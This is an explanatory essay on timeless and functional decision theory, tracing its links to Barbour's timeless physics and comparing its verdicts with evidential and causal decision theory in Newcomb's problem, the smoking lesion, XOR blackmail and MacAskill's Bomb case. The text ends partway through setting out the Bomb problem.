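Yudkowsky's physics posts draw on the work of the physicist Julian Barbour. In standard quantum mechanics, a function ψ(r, t) assigns a complex number to every possible arrangement r of all the particles in the universe, at every time t. *Timeless Physics* (2008) explains Barbour's proposal to drop t. Because the universe keeps expanding, no arrangement ever recurs, so specifying r is nearly as good as specifying both r and t. Nobody observes t directly. People tell the time from watches, stars and memories, which are arrangements of particles and so already part of r. Without t, the universe is an unchanging mathematical object, and time consists of relations inside it.

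Barbour (2009), in *The Nature of Time*, argues that duration is redundant as a fundamental concept and that the behaviour of clocks emerges from a timeless law that governs change. Physicists and philosophers have not settled whether he is right. Evans (2010), in *From timeless physical theory to timelessness*, considers the claim dubious for Barbour's version of general relativity but warranted for his interpretation of quantum gravity. Yudkowsky warned at the top of his post that the idea had no experimental proof and was not standard physics.

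Two days later, in *Timeless Causality* (2008), he asked how anyone could tell causes from effects without knowing which came first. He proposed a statistical test. For example, the weather affects how many umbrellas and ice creams a shop sells, and sales of both affect the day's takings. Someone who already knows the weather learns little about ice cream sales from umbrella sales, but someone who knows only the takings learns a lot, because whatever didn't come from umbrellas came from ice cream. Even without information about timing, this asymmetry suggests that the weather affects sales and sales affect takings.

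Some commenters on the post weren't convinced. One described a buyer who spends the money in two bank accounts on two windows of equal mass, which vandals then break. Here the test identifies the broken glass as the cause of the purchase. Another commenter replied that the example was unfair, since the two masses always match. A third asked how Yudkowsky could claim to have given up time while keeping causality.

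The series also includes *Timeless Control* (2008), which discusses how anyone can control a future that physics determines. It describes the block universe, in which all of space and time forms one four-dimensional whole, and notes that many people think special relativity suggests this picture even without Barbour's ideas. Yudkowsky says that people go wrong when they mix talk from inside time with talk from outside it, as in "The future is already written." The word "already" belongs to talk from inside time, but there is no date at which the whole block, including people making choices, was finished.

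These posts are connected to the decision theory. Yudkowsky says in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that he had explained much of what TDT implies about free will in posts such as *Timeless Control*, without mentioning the theory. Years later, a reader added *Timeless Control* and *Timeless Causality* to the Alignment Forum's tag for timeless decision theory. *Timeless physics*, a RationalWiki article, goes further, claiming that LessWrong develops some of its "odder local ideas" from Barbour's, though that sentence doesn't mention decision theory.

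Yudkowsky's recollection suggests that TDT did not come from Barbour. In *Timeless Physics*, he argues that a single moment can never change, and says he believes he reached this argument before reading Barbour, while he was already developing a then unpublished decision theory for Newcomb-like problems. He qualifies this with "if I recall correctly", and no other record of which came first seems to be available.

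### What the physics does in the theory

Yudkowsky returns to the physics in the last part of the TDT paper, after setting out the decision procedure. He discusses relativity's picture of the universe as a "timeless crystal", in which the past and the future are equally fixed, and asks what a choice could be in such a universe. He answers that a decision determines an outcome without changing it.

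This is a reply to people who think that a fixed future leaves them nothing to decide. Carl might have the same worry about free will, and he could give the same reply. The decision procedure doesn't use the crystal. To apply the procedure, an agent needs her utilities, her probabilities, and a graph with a node for the output of her decision function. She can skip the discussion of relativity and get the same answer in every problem.

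*Timeless Causality* is more relevant to the procedure, because TDT needs causal arrows, such as the one from the predictor's forecast to the contents of box B. Anyone who thinks time is unreal will want another way to decide the direction of those arrows, and the statistical test is meant to provide one. But CDT needs the arrows just as much, so if there were no causes without time, Carl couldn't do his calculations either.

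### Other guesses about the name

In 2009 a LessWrong commenter who admitted to not having tried to decipher the theory thought it very unlikely that denying time was essential to it. The commenter called the denial of time a mistake and argued that even Barbour's mathematics doesn't require it, since a formula from the physicist David Bohm can recover histories from a timeless wavefunction. The commenter didn't want a real advance in decision theory tied to a wrong view of what exists, and said somebody should restate the theory without it. Yudkowsky's one-sentence version already does this, and none of the theories in this family includes the claim that time is unreal.

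Under TDT, an agent's decision shouldn't vary with the time at which she considers it, as long as her information stays the same. But TDT lets her update on what she sees, so she may plan one thing on Thursday and prefer another on Friday after learning something new. Someone replied that TDT only requires that decisions not vary with when one considers them, but that description fits updateless theories better.

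In the LessWrong discussion *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*, a participant guesses that the theories get their name because they calculate what an agent at the start of time would commit herself to doing in the present situation. This describes updateless theories fairly well, since they choose a policy by its value before any observations come in, although "the start of time" is a figure of speech. It doesn't describe TDT, and the participant had just corrected himself for writing "TDT" where he meant updateless decision theory.

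Another participant took "timeless" to mean that the agent deliberates in no time at all. He worried that real agents could never do this because their computing power is limited. The thread's author told him that the word doesn't mean this, and he withdrew the objection. No theory in the family requires instant deliberation. The product of 123 and 456 isn't tied to any particular time, but working it out takes most people a minute or so, and an agent in Newcomb's problem may need much longer to reach her decision.

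### The same advice on any view of time

Suppose three agents who follow TDT face Newcomb's problem. One thinks that time flows and only the present exists, another accepts the block universe, and the third agrees with Julian Barbour that time does not exist. Each needs to know the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy, and that the prediction depends on the output of her decision function. All three then do the same calculation and take one box. The third agent regards the days of the prediction and the choice as relations between arrangements of particles, but this doesn't affect her decision because the calculation doesn't refer to either day.

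The first agent might object that the future is open, so on Thursday there was not yet any fact about her choice for the predictor to know. But TDT requires only a fact about what her decision function returns for given inputs. That fact holds before anyone computes it, just as 8,053 was prime before anyone checked, which she presumably accepts. It could still be open whether she will carry out the function faithfully or whether chance will interfere.

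That would make her harder to predict. If it reduced the predictor's accuracy from 99% to 60%, one-boxing would be worth 0.6 × $1,000,000 = $600,000, and two-boxing would be worth 0.4 × $1,001,000 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $401,000. She should still take one box, as she should whenever his accuracy is above 50.05%. Her view of time could therefore affect TDT's advice only by changing her estimate of his accuracy, and his record with earlier players is much better evidence about that.

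## How the theories differ from evidential decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) is easy to mistake for evidential decision theory (EDT) under another name, because both recommend taking only one box in Newcomb's problem, with the same expected payoffs.

As published, EDT and FDT differ in which correlations they count between an agent's act and the world. EDT counts all of them, while FDT counts only those that exist because something depends on the output of the agent's decision function. When a correlation has some other source, the two theories can lead to opposite choices. It is harder to say exactly which correlations FDT should count, and one critic argues that the obvious answer would make it a kind of EDT.

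### The same choices for different reasons

In the prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, an EDT agent cooperates because her cooperation would be evidence that her twin is cooperating too, while an FDT agent cooperates because both twins' choices depend on the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the way FDT arrives at cooperation is closer to the method of causal decision theory (CDT) than to that of EDT, even though CDT recommends defecting.

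The theories also agree in a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, which Soares and Levinstein retell. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already used a perfect prediction of where she will be to decide whether to wait in Damascus or Aleppo, and she will die if they are in the same city. She values her life at $1,000 and can travel for free. She can also buy a truly random coin for $1 and flip it to choose the city, and Death cannot predict how it will land.

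If the agent buys the coin, she has a 50% chance of survival, so her expected payoff is 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. If she doesn't, she will certainly die and get nothing. EDT and FDT both recommend buying it. A CDT agent doesn't buy it, because she holds Death's location fixed when she weighs her options, so at least one city always seems to offer at least a 50% chance of survival for free.

Soares and Levinstein think EDT gets such cases right for the wrong reason. An EDT agent buys the coin because buyers tend to survive, whereas an FDT agent buys it because Death's forecast depends on the function she uses to choose. The EDT agent would give just as much weight to a correlation that had nothing to do with how she decides.

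Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the underlying difference with an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that a sensible person took the $1, we will suspect that she had a good reason, perhaps because a stranger nearby was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But suppose she took the $100. If she had taken the $1 instead, she would have been $99 poorer. EDT evaluates an act by what it would be evidence of, as in the first case. CDT and FDT both evaluate it by what would happen if the agent did it, as in the second, but they differ in what else they change in the imagined case.

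### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion problem takes place in an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. Some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. An agent is deciding whether to smoke and cannot find out whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

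Yudkowsky and Soares model Eve, their EDT agent, as believing that smokers have the lesion and non-smokers don't. Her sums are then:

- Refraining: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Smoking: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Eve therefore doesn't smoke. The figures are the same as in Newcomb's problem because Yudkowsky and Soares reuse her model of that problem, with smoking in place of two-boxing and survival in place of the full box.

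Carl, the CDT agent, can reuse his model too. Smoking doesn't affect his chance of cancer, so he smokes for the extra $1,000, just as he took both boxes.

Fiona, the FDT agent, uses a different graph for each problem. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from her decision function to the predictor's forecast, but in the lesion problem no arrow runs from it to the cancer. The lesion doesn't contain a model of her, and it would do the same damage whatever she decided. She therefore imagines the same chance of cancer whether she smokes or refrains, and she smokes.

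Her full calculation is more complicated, because the lesion changes what she wants. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that she values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at minus $1 if she doesn't, and that she can't tell which preferences she has. So she may be running either of two decision functions. To evaluate smoking, she sets the output of the one that goes with the lesion. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that she has it, and knows that she wouldn't smoke without it. Her sums are:

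- Smoking: 0.2 × ($10,000 + $1,000) + 0.8 × $990,000 = $794,200.
- Refraining: 0.2 × $10,000 + 0.8 × $990,000 = $794,000.

The $10,000 comes from the 1% chance of survival with the lesion, and the $990,000 comes from the 99% chance without it. The chance that she has the lesion is 20% in both sums. Smoking is better by $200, which is the $1,000 pleasure multiplied by the 20% chance that she would feel it.

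So Fiona takes one box and smokes. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent couldn't consistently do both. They reasoned that in each problem, something the agent's act cannot affect has settled whether she gets the million, and she only chooses whether to take a sure $1,000 as well. In 1969, Nozick had challenged one-boxers to name a difference between Newcomb's problem and problems like the smoking lesion.

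Yudkowsky answers with a test that even a causal decision theorist can accept. If Carl were offered a way to bind himself to taking one box before the predictor had studied him, he would accept, because binding himself would cause the predictor to fill the box. If he were offered a way to bind himself not to smoke before any cancer had developed, he would decline, because it wouldn't improve his chance of survival. So the two problems differ in a way that matters to decisions, even by Carl's standards. The test doesn't show that he should take one box when he has made no such commitment.

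### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT can deny that an evidential agent would refrain from smoking. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed the best-known argument for this, the tickle defence, in 1984. If the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them a craving, an agent who notices the craving already expects to get cancer with 99% probability, whether or not she smokes. Smoking is then worth $11,000 to her and refraining $10,000, so she smokes. In statistical terms, the craving "screens off" the lesion from the act, meaning that once she knows about the craving, the act gives her no further evidence about the lesion.

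Yudkowsky points out that EDT with this addition at first seems to give the answers he wants in both problems. The agent smokes, and nothing so far has stopped her from taking one box. Fiona makes the same choices, so the lesion problem would no longer distinguish EDT from FDT.

But Eells wanted the defence to cover agents who cannot observe their own cravings. In his extended version, the meta-tickle defence, the agent makes a tentative decision, treats it as evidence about herself, and reconsiders. She repeats this until her decision stops changing, though Yudkowsky notes that it may never settle. Eells concluded that such an agent would smoke and take both boxes, as CDT recommends. Most decision theorists at the time thought that taking both boxes was rational, so they counted this in the defence's favour. It is a serious drawback for anyone who valued EDT because it recommends taking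 one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of the criticism of the lesion problem, and agree with Eells that an agent who doesn't know her own desires is unrealistic. They add that the problem is unfair to Eve, the EDT agent, because it gives her false beliefs. If she lives among other EDT agents, none of them smoke, so there is no correlation between smoking and the lesion. Her beliefs could be true only if the people around her decided in some other way without her knowing it.

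*Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality* calls the smoking lesion problem "badly confused", says it is included only for its historical importance, and recommends that philosophers abandon it. Yet the paper's abstract lists it as a problem where FDT does better than EDT. Readers who know only the abstract will think that the case against EDT depends on the smoking lesion more than it does.

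### XOR blackmail

Soares and Benja Fallenstein described a cleaner test, called XOR blackmail, in 2015. XOR is short for "exclusive or", which in logic means that exactly one of two things is true.

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and perfectly predicts whether she would pay if he sent her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter if and only if either she has no termites and would pay, or she has termites and would not pay. The letter tells her this.

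There are four possible cases:

| Termites? | What she would do on getting the letter | Does the letter arrive? | Her loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pay | No | $1,000,000 |
| Yes | Refuse | Yes | $1,000,000 |
| No | Pay | Yes | $1,000 |
| No | Refuse | No | $0 |

Let p be the probability, before any letter arrives, that the house has termites. The expected losses are:

- For someone who would pay: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000.
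- For someone who would refuse: p × $1,000,000.

If p is 1%, these come to $10,990 and $10,000. The difference is $990, because a payer has a 99% chance of having a sound house and losing $1,000 for nothing.

Suppose the letter has arrived and Eve is deciding whether to pay. Given the letter and her paying, she is certain to have no termites and loses $1,000. Given the letter and her refusing, she is certain to have termites and loses $1,000,000, so she pays. Anyone who can predict her well can take her money by arranging for her payment to be good news.

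Eve is right that everyone who receives the letter and pays has a sound house, and that everyone who receives it and refuses has termites. But consider 10,000 homeowners, 100 of whom have termites. If all 10,000 are payers, the predictor sends 9,900 letters, and the owners lose $100 million to termites and $9.9 million to the predictor. If all 10,000 are refusers, the predictor sends 100 letters, and the owners lose only the $100 million. The same 100 houses have termites either way. Refusers who get letters look unlucky only because the predictor writes to refusers whose houses are infested and to payers whose houses are not.

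Soares and Levinstein expect some readers will still be tempted to pay. A committed evidential theorist can say that someone holding the letter should want to be among the people who pay, since they all turn out to be $999,000 better off than those who refuse. The objection is that paying has no influence of any kind on the termites, which neither respond to the payment nor predict it.

### Two reasons to refuse

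Carl and Fiona both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. In Carl's graph, the termites come before his act, so paying cannot change the chance that he has them. When he imagines paying, he imagines that the letter has still arrived, the house is in the same condition, and he has $1,000 less. If he does have termites, he is imagining that a perfect predictor has made a mistake, since the predictor never sends the letter to someone who has termites and would pay.

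When Fiona imagines paying, she imagines that her decision function returns "pay" on receiving the letter. The predictor's forecast depends on that output, so in her hypothetical the output changes whether the letter arrives but not whether she has termites. She treats the letter as an input to her function and keeps the probability p of termites from before it came. Her expected loss is $10,990 if she pays and $10,000 if she refuses, so she refuses. If she has received the letter and does have termites, she will say that had she been going to pay, she would still have had termites but would not have received the letter.

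Soares and Levinstein describe her reasoning slightly differently, saying that she would lose $1,001,000 if she had termites and paid. With a perfect predictor this couldn't happen, because she would get no letter and pay nothing. Paying and refusing are then equally bad if she has termites, and refusing is $1,000 better if she doesn't, so she should still refuse.

The tickle defence doesn't help Eve in XOR blackmail. In the lesion problem, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion once she has noticed her craving. But in XOR blackmail, refusing would still be a sure sign of termites even if she knew all her own desires and knew that she was going to pay. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the only way to stop her paying is to make her assign zero probability to it, so that she cannot consider it. Someone else would have to work out the right answer for her beforehand.

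Another case involves no predictor. An agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. Suppose Eve believes that she almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be a sign that a ray had struck her, and she would expect to lose $900 overall. So she takes the $1, which confirms her belief. Carl and Fiona take the $100, because their decisions don't affect the cosmic rays.

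Eve would take the $100 if she had started out expecting to. This case is therefore weaker evidence against EDT than XOR blackmail, since EDT's defenders can ask why she would ever have held the odd belief that she wouldn't take it. The case still shows that Eve's choice can depend on her prior opinion of what she will do, while Carl's and Fiona's choices here do not.

### Causal or evidential?

The founding texts mostly place the theories on the causal side. Yudkowsky notes that some people call a decision theory causal if it uses inherently causal language, and that timeless decision theory (TDT) is causal by this definition. He says that TDT and causal decision theory (CDT) differ mainly in the probabilities they assign to what would have happened. TDT would not be causal under a narrower definition that has an agent consider only the effects of her physical act.

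Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT "a cousin of CDT". Soares and Levinstein say that FDT and CDT have much the same structure, and that FDT corrects CDT's mistake of treating some relevant correlations as spurious. They say EDT makes the opposite mistake of treating some spurious correlations as relevant.

But the texts also give some support to the evidential reading. Yudkowsky describes the TDT agent as evaluating expected utility "conditional upon the output" of her computation, which is how an evidential theorist would put it. In 2009, Wei Dai called Yudkowsky's theory a causal form of TDT and his own formulation an evidential one. In Dai's version, the agent provisionally assumes that her decision program is logically equivalent to a given strategy and works out how much utility to expect. He thought this was simpler and asked what advantage the causal approach had. Someone suggested that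 the difference between the two approaches might disappear in an updateless theory, but wasn't sure.

The FDT paper leaves room for an evidential version in a footnote. Some functional decision theorists, it says, hope to replace the intervention in the formula with ordinary conditioning. The agent would then maximize

E(V | FDT(P, x) = a)

The symbols mean the same as in the published formula. The agent supposes she has learned that her decision function returns a for the input x, and calculates how well off she would then expect to be. This calculation doesn't require a graph of what depends on what.

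Even this version differs from ordinary EDT, because the agent conditions on the output of a function instead of on her act. An agent who used it with her beliefs from before the letter arrived would refuse to pay in XOR blackmail. Learning that she is a refuser wouldn't change her beliefs about the termites, so she would compare the same expected losses as Fiona, $10,990 and $10,000. She would also take the $100 in the cosmic ray case, because a ray that reverses her act doesn't change the function's output.

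Yudkowsky and Soares don't adopt the evidential version, because nobody has defined the conditional probabilities it needs. If the function returns "refuse", then "the function returns 'pay'" is logically false, and standard probability theory gives no way to condition on it. They therefore require a graph of the dependencies as an input.

### The case that FDT collapses

In the 2026 essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog uses this gap to argue against the whole theory. Bentham's Bulldog considers the most obvious way for an agent to suppose that her decision function returns a given output. The agent imagines learning that her algorithm returns one-boxing and works out how much money she should then expect, then does the same for two-boxing and compares the results.

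He argues that this turns FDT into updateless EDT. Suppose a gene strongly correlates with two-boxing, and the predictor in Newcomb's problem just checks whether people have it. The agent's decision doesn't affect whether she has the gene, and the predictor isn't modelling her reasoning, so FDT is supposed to recommend taking both boxes. But if she learned that her algorithm returns one-boxing, she would conclude that she probably lacks the gene and that box B is probably full. If the correlation is 99%, she gets Eve's figures of $990,000 and $11,000, and takes one box.

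The smoking lesion gives the same result. If an agent learned that her algorithm returns smoking, she would think it more likely that she has the lesion, so she would refrain. FDT would then be open to an objection that its supporters have used against EDT.

Bentham's Bulldog next considers a repair in which the agent counts only what her output tells her about the outputs of other algorithms. A lesion isn't an algorithm, so she could ignore it and smoke. He replies with a modified case in which the lesion is harmless in itself, but an algorithm checks whether each person has it. If it finds the lesion, it damages the person's health and makes her more likely to smoke. The algorithm's output now correlates with the agent's, so under the repaired theory she again refrains from smoking, although the algorithm takes no account of her decision.

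These examples show where the readings differ. In the table, "EDT" means EDT without the tickle defence, and the last column follows Bentham's Bulldog's reading.

| Problem | EDT | CDT | FDT as published | FDT read as conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Newcomb's problem with a predictor who checks a gene | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
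| Smoking lesion | Refrain | Smoke | Smoke | Refrain |
| XOR blackmail | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

XOR blackmail distinguishes FDT from ordinary EDT but not from updateless EDT. Only the chewing-gum gene problem and the smoking lesion problem can distinguish FDT from updateless EDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares have advised philosophers to stop using the smoking lesion problem.

Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT needs a measure of how far one algorithm's output depends on another's. The measure can't be the correlation between their decisions, because that leads back to EDT, and it can't rest on irrelevant resemblances, such as whether two agents make similar jokes. He says he understands how confident to be that a similar but not identical twin will cooperate if he does. But he doesn't see what further fact about the two of them the measure could describe, and he doubts that anyone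 will find one.

### What supporters can reply

One reply is that FDT's published formula doesn't use the reading that Bentham's Bulldog attacks, so FDT as defined is not updateless EDT. Fiona, an agent who follows FDT, uses a graph in which no arrow runs from her function to the gene, the lesion or the algorithm that checks for the lesion, so she treats all three as fixed when she compares her options. She therefore takes both boxes when the predictor checks a gene, and she smokes in both versions of the lesion problem.

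This answers the charge that the two theories are the same, but not the charge that FDT is incomplete, because somebody still has to draw the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares say that how to infer these dependencies from observation and experiment may be the largest open problem in the study of FDT. The standard examples make it clear where the arrows go. When it is unclear, the formula doesn't help, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks nobody can fill this gap.

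Another reply is that the evidential reading may not lead an agent to refrain from smoking. The statement "my algorithm returns smoking" can be read in two ways. If it identifies which algorithm she has, it is evidence about the lesion. If it describes what one particular function returns for particular inputs, it is a fact of logic, like the product of two numbers, and it is hard to see how it could be evidence about her arteries.

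Yudkowsky's treatment of a similar problem in the TDT paper relies on this distinction. He replaces smoking with chewing gum because smoking really does cause cancer. In his story, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Everyone is better off chewing gum, but chewing is a sign of having the gene.

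To explain how the correlation could persist once people knew these figures, Yudkowsky supposes that people without the gene follow EDT and avoid gum, while people with it use a different procedure and chew. The gene determines which procedure a person uses, but not what either procedure returns. An agent who is unsure whether she has the gene can therefore ask what would follow if the second procedure returned "avoid gum". Everyone with the gene would then avoid gum, so more of them would die, and avoiding gum would no longer be a sign of good health. He concludes that she has no reason to avoid it.

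The same reasoning applies to the predictor who checks a gene. If the gene correlates with two-boxing even among people who reason exactly as the agent does, it must be changing either the function they use or the inputs to it. If the agent knows both, she gains no further evidence about the gene by learning the output. This is much like the tickle defence, except that the agent knows her own decision function rather than her craving.

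The reply is promising, but it assumes that an agent can separate her uncertainty about which function she is running from her uncertainty about what that function returns. People mostly learn what they are like by seeing what they decide, so they would find the two hard to separate. Until someone defines conditional probabilities for false statements of logic, nobody can prove in general that the evidential version of FDT would ignore the gene.

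Supporters could also accept the collapse and adopt the evidential version, which was close to Dai's approach from the beginning. They would have to give up the claim that FDT always ignores correlations like the one in the smoking lesion problem. Their theory would still recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, cooperating with an exact twin, and throwing away the termite letter.

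## Does the agent ignore what she can already see?

Fiona, the FDT agent, throws away the termite letter because she bases her decision on how likely termites were before it arrived. This can look like a refusal to learn from evidence, especially when she also seems to disregard a box of money in plain view. Some readers conclude that an FDT agent doesn't believe what she sees. Others conclude that FDT must be about which disposition to have or which program to run, rather than what to do.

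An FDT agent believes what she sees, and FDT is meant to guide which act she performs. Its advice is still strange. In one well-known problem, an agent who follows FDT sets off a bomb that she can see, and the critics who say so have read the theory correctly.

### Two full boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares take their main example, Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). The sums and the predictor's accuracy are as before, but the predictor has put the million in box B if and only if he predicted that the agent would leave box A behind after seeing both boxes full. The agent looks and sees that both are full.

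Eve, who follows EDT, and Carl, who follows CDT, would add this observation to what they know and then compare their options. Together the boxes hold $1,001,000, and box B alone holds $1,000,000, so each would take both. Because the predictor can foresee this, Eve and Carl nearly always find box B empty and leave with $1,000.

Fiona asks what her decision function should return when its input is a full box. She also knows that if she ever found box B empty, she would take both boxes for the $1,000. Her calculation is:

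| Output on seeing a full box | If the predictor is right (99%) | If the predictor is wrong (1%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | Box B is full and she takes it: $1,000,000 | Box B is empty and she takes both: $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Two-boxing | Box B is empty and she takes both: $1,000 | Box B is full and she takes both: $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

She takes only box B and leaves with a million dollars. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint part of the second sum as "$110,00". It should be $10,010, which makes $11,000 with the remaining $990.) One-boxing earns more on average whenever the predictor's accuracy is above about 50.03%, so, as with opaque boxes, he doesn't have to be nearly infallible.

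### What the observation does

Fiona has no doubt that box B is full. If a bystander offered her $20 to say correctly what was in it, she would say "a million dollars" and collect the $20.

Fiona uses the observation differently from Carl. When Carl sees the full box, he gives every case with an empty box a probability of zero and compares his options in the cases that remain. Fiona's model contains two variables for her decision function, one for its output when she sees a full box and one for when she sees an empty box. When she sees the full box, she knows that the first output will determine her action, so she sets only that variable.

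When she supposes that this output is two-boxing, the predictor's forecast changes in her model, and so do the contents of the box. She therefore imagines that she would probably have seen an empty box. This is only a hypothetical, and she still knows that the box in front of her is full.

The wording of the FDT paper makes this easy to miss. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Fiona "does not react to observations by conditioning her distribution", which sounds like a refusal to learn. Their formula for this problem is also confusing, because it lists the observation of a full box beside the intervention, as Carl's formula does, although the sums that follow include cases in which the box is empty.

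Fiona's behaviour is better evidence that she takes account of what she sees. Suppose the predictor has made one of his rare mistakes and box B is empty. She now chooses her decision procedure's output for the case where she sees box B empty. The predictor forecast only what she would do on seeing two full boxes, so his forecast doesn't depend on this output. Her expected payoff is the same $990,010 as before if she takes both boxes, and $990,000 if she takes only the empty one. The $10 difference comes from a 1% chance of getting $1,000. She therefore takes both boxes when box B is empty, but only box B when it is full.

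### Choosing a sandwich

Even a careful critic can come away thinking that FDT ignores evidence. Abram Demski, a researcher who defends theories of this family, had told MacAskill that FDT should do well by expected utility as judged from the agent's prior, meaning her probabilities before she made her observations. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects with the example of someone choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. She used to think she preferred avocado, but she has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that by Demski's standard she should eat the avocado sandwich, which is absurd, and says that FDT as he understands it would also choose avocado.

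Demski replied beneath MacAskill's post that the agent uses her prior to evaluate plans for responding to what she learns, and that "eat whichever I turn out to like" is one of those plans. Suppose that before the tasting she thought it 70% likely that she would prefer avocado, and that her preferred sandwich is worth $10 to her and the other $6. Always eating avocado has an expected value of 0.7 × $10 + 0.3 × $6 = $8.80, while eating whichever one she turns out to prefer is worth $10. The second plan is better by her prior, so she should eat hummus if she finds that she prefers it.

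So in most decisions, ranking responses by the prior gives the same advice as updating on the evidence and choosing in the ordinary way. The two methods give different advice when what the agent sees, or what she stands to gain elsewhere, depends on a forecast of how she would respond to seeing it. They agree in the sandwich example because what was in the sandwiches didn't depend on a forecast of how she would react to their taste.

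The misconception comes partly from the older name for this feature, "updatelessness". Vaniver, a commenter who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, recalled being confused for a while because the term sounded like advice to take no input from the environment. It meant considering one's effect on the other situations one might have been in.

### Why anyone would leave the $1,000

Yudkowsky and Soares say the most common view is that taking both transparent boxes is rational. They try to weaken that view with a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city if she promises to pay him $1,000 on arrival. He can't enforce the promise, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left in the desert would cost her the equivalent of $1,000,000.

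Carl and Eve would each refuse to pay once safely in the city. The driver predicts this and leaves them in the desert. Fiona would pay, so he gives her the ride. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the transparent-box problem restated. Being in the city corresponds to seeing the full box, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000. Yet many people who would take both boxes think that the hitchhiker should pay.

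They suggest that the difference comes from how each story is told. The box story draws attention to the money the agent leaves behind, and the desert story to the danger of dying. Cheating the driver would also mean betraying someone who saved her life. This last point could weaken their case, because if people favour paying on the grounds that the driver deserves his money, that judgement doesn't support leaving $1,000 in a box where it does nobody any good.

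The argument about information doesn't depend on gratitude. With opaque boxes, Eve takes one box and expects $990,000. With transparent boxes, she would take both even if she saw that box B was full, so she expects only $11,000. She would pay up to $979,000 to face the boxes blindfolded, if she could arrange it before the predictor made his forecast. Fiona wouldn't pay for a blindfold, because seeing the boxes doesn't make her worse off.

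### An act or a disposition?

People who find FDT's advice hard to believe sometimes reinterpret it as the claim that it is good to be the sort of person who leaves the $1,000, or that an engineer should build a machine that leaves it. They don't take it as a claim about whether leaving the money is the right thing to do.

Much in the texts supports this reading. Yudkowsky and Soares say that there are benefits to being "the kind of agent" who makes certain choices, and that an FDT agent has "the optimal predisposition" for any fair problem she meets. They judge a decision theory by how rich the agents who follow it become. In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares says that he is always inclined to evaluate CDT as an algorithm, by asking what a machine that followed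 its equation to the letter would do.

MacAskill collects passages of this kind and says he can't tell whether FDT is meant to assess acts, characters or decision procedures. He uses chess to explain how a standard for which acts are rational may differ from the best method for choosing them. Checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thinks about nothing else will play badly. She does better with rules of thumb, such as keeping her queen back early in the game. MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be standards for acts. If FDT is only a method, he says, it isn't their rival, and it isn't a very good method either, since no human brain could do its calculations at every moment.

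FDT is meant as a standard for acts, though. The FDT paper's abstract calls it a "normative principle for action", and its formula ranks the actions open to the agent, as the formulas of causal and evidential decision theory do. Soares and Levinstein also insist that it doesn't prescribe what kind of person to be. Demski replied to MacAskill that FDT evaluates the output of the agent's algorithm for the inputs she actually has. That output is narrower than a whole character or program, and it determines what she does now.

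Yudkowsky and Soares also consider and reject a theory they call FDT′, in which the agent does ask which program to run. Fiona asks what would follow if her own decision function returned a different output, whereas an FDT′ agent asks what would follow if she used a different function. The FDT′ agent works out how well she would do with each function on a list, then copies the behaviour of the best one. The list doesn't include her actual decision function, which is the one searching it.

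FDT′ still needs counterpossibles to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. It looks attractive because it seems to avoid them, since an agent could logically have had a different function. Suppose an FDT′ agent has just two candidates on her list, "take one box" and "take both boxes". The predictor studied the function she actually has. If she imagines swapping in a candidate while his forecast stays the same, taking both boxes comes out $1,000 better, as it does for Carl. To get any other answer, she has to imagine that everyone who predicted her real function made the forecast that would fit the candidate. This requires a counterpossible, because she is supposing that her real function behaved in a way it doesn't.

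The two questions can also have different answers. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who rewards only those followers. Anyone expecting to meet this predictor should want to be running the alphabetical program. That doesn't make it a good way to decide what to do, and FDT doesn't imply that it is. MacAskill makes a similar point with a world where followers of FDT are burned at the stake. Following FDT would be bad for you there, but this is no evidence about which acts are rational.

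### The bomb

Since FDT judges acts, its supporters have to defend the acts it recommends. MacAskill's Bomb is the best-known test.

An agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but she can see a live bomb in it that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of her. He put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and otherwise kept Left empty. His predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. He left a note saying that he had predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe, her life is happy, and nobody will ever predict her again.

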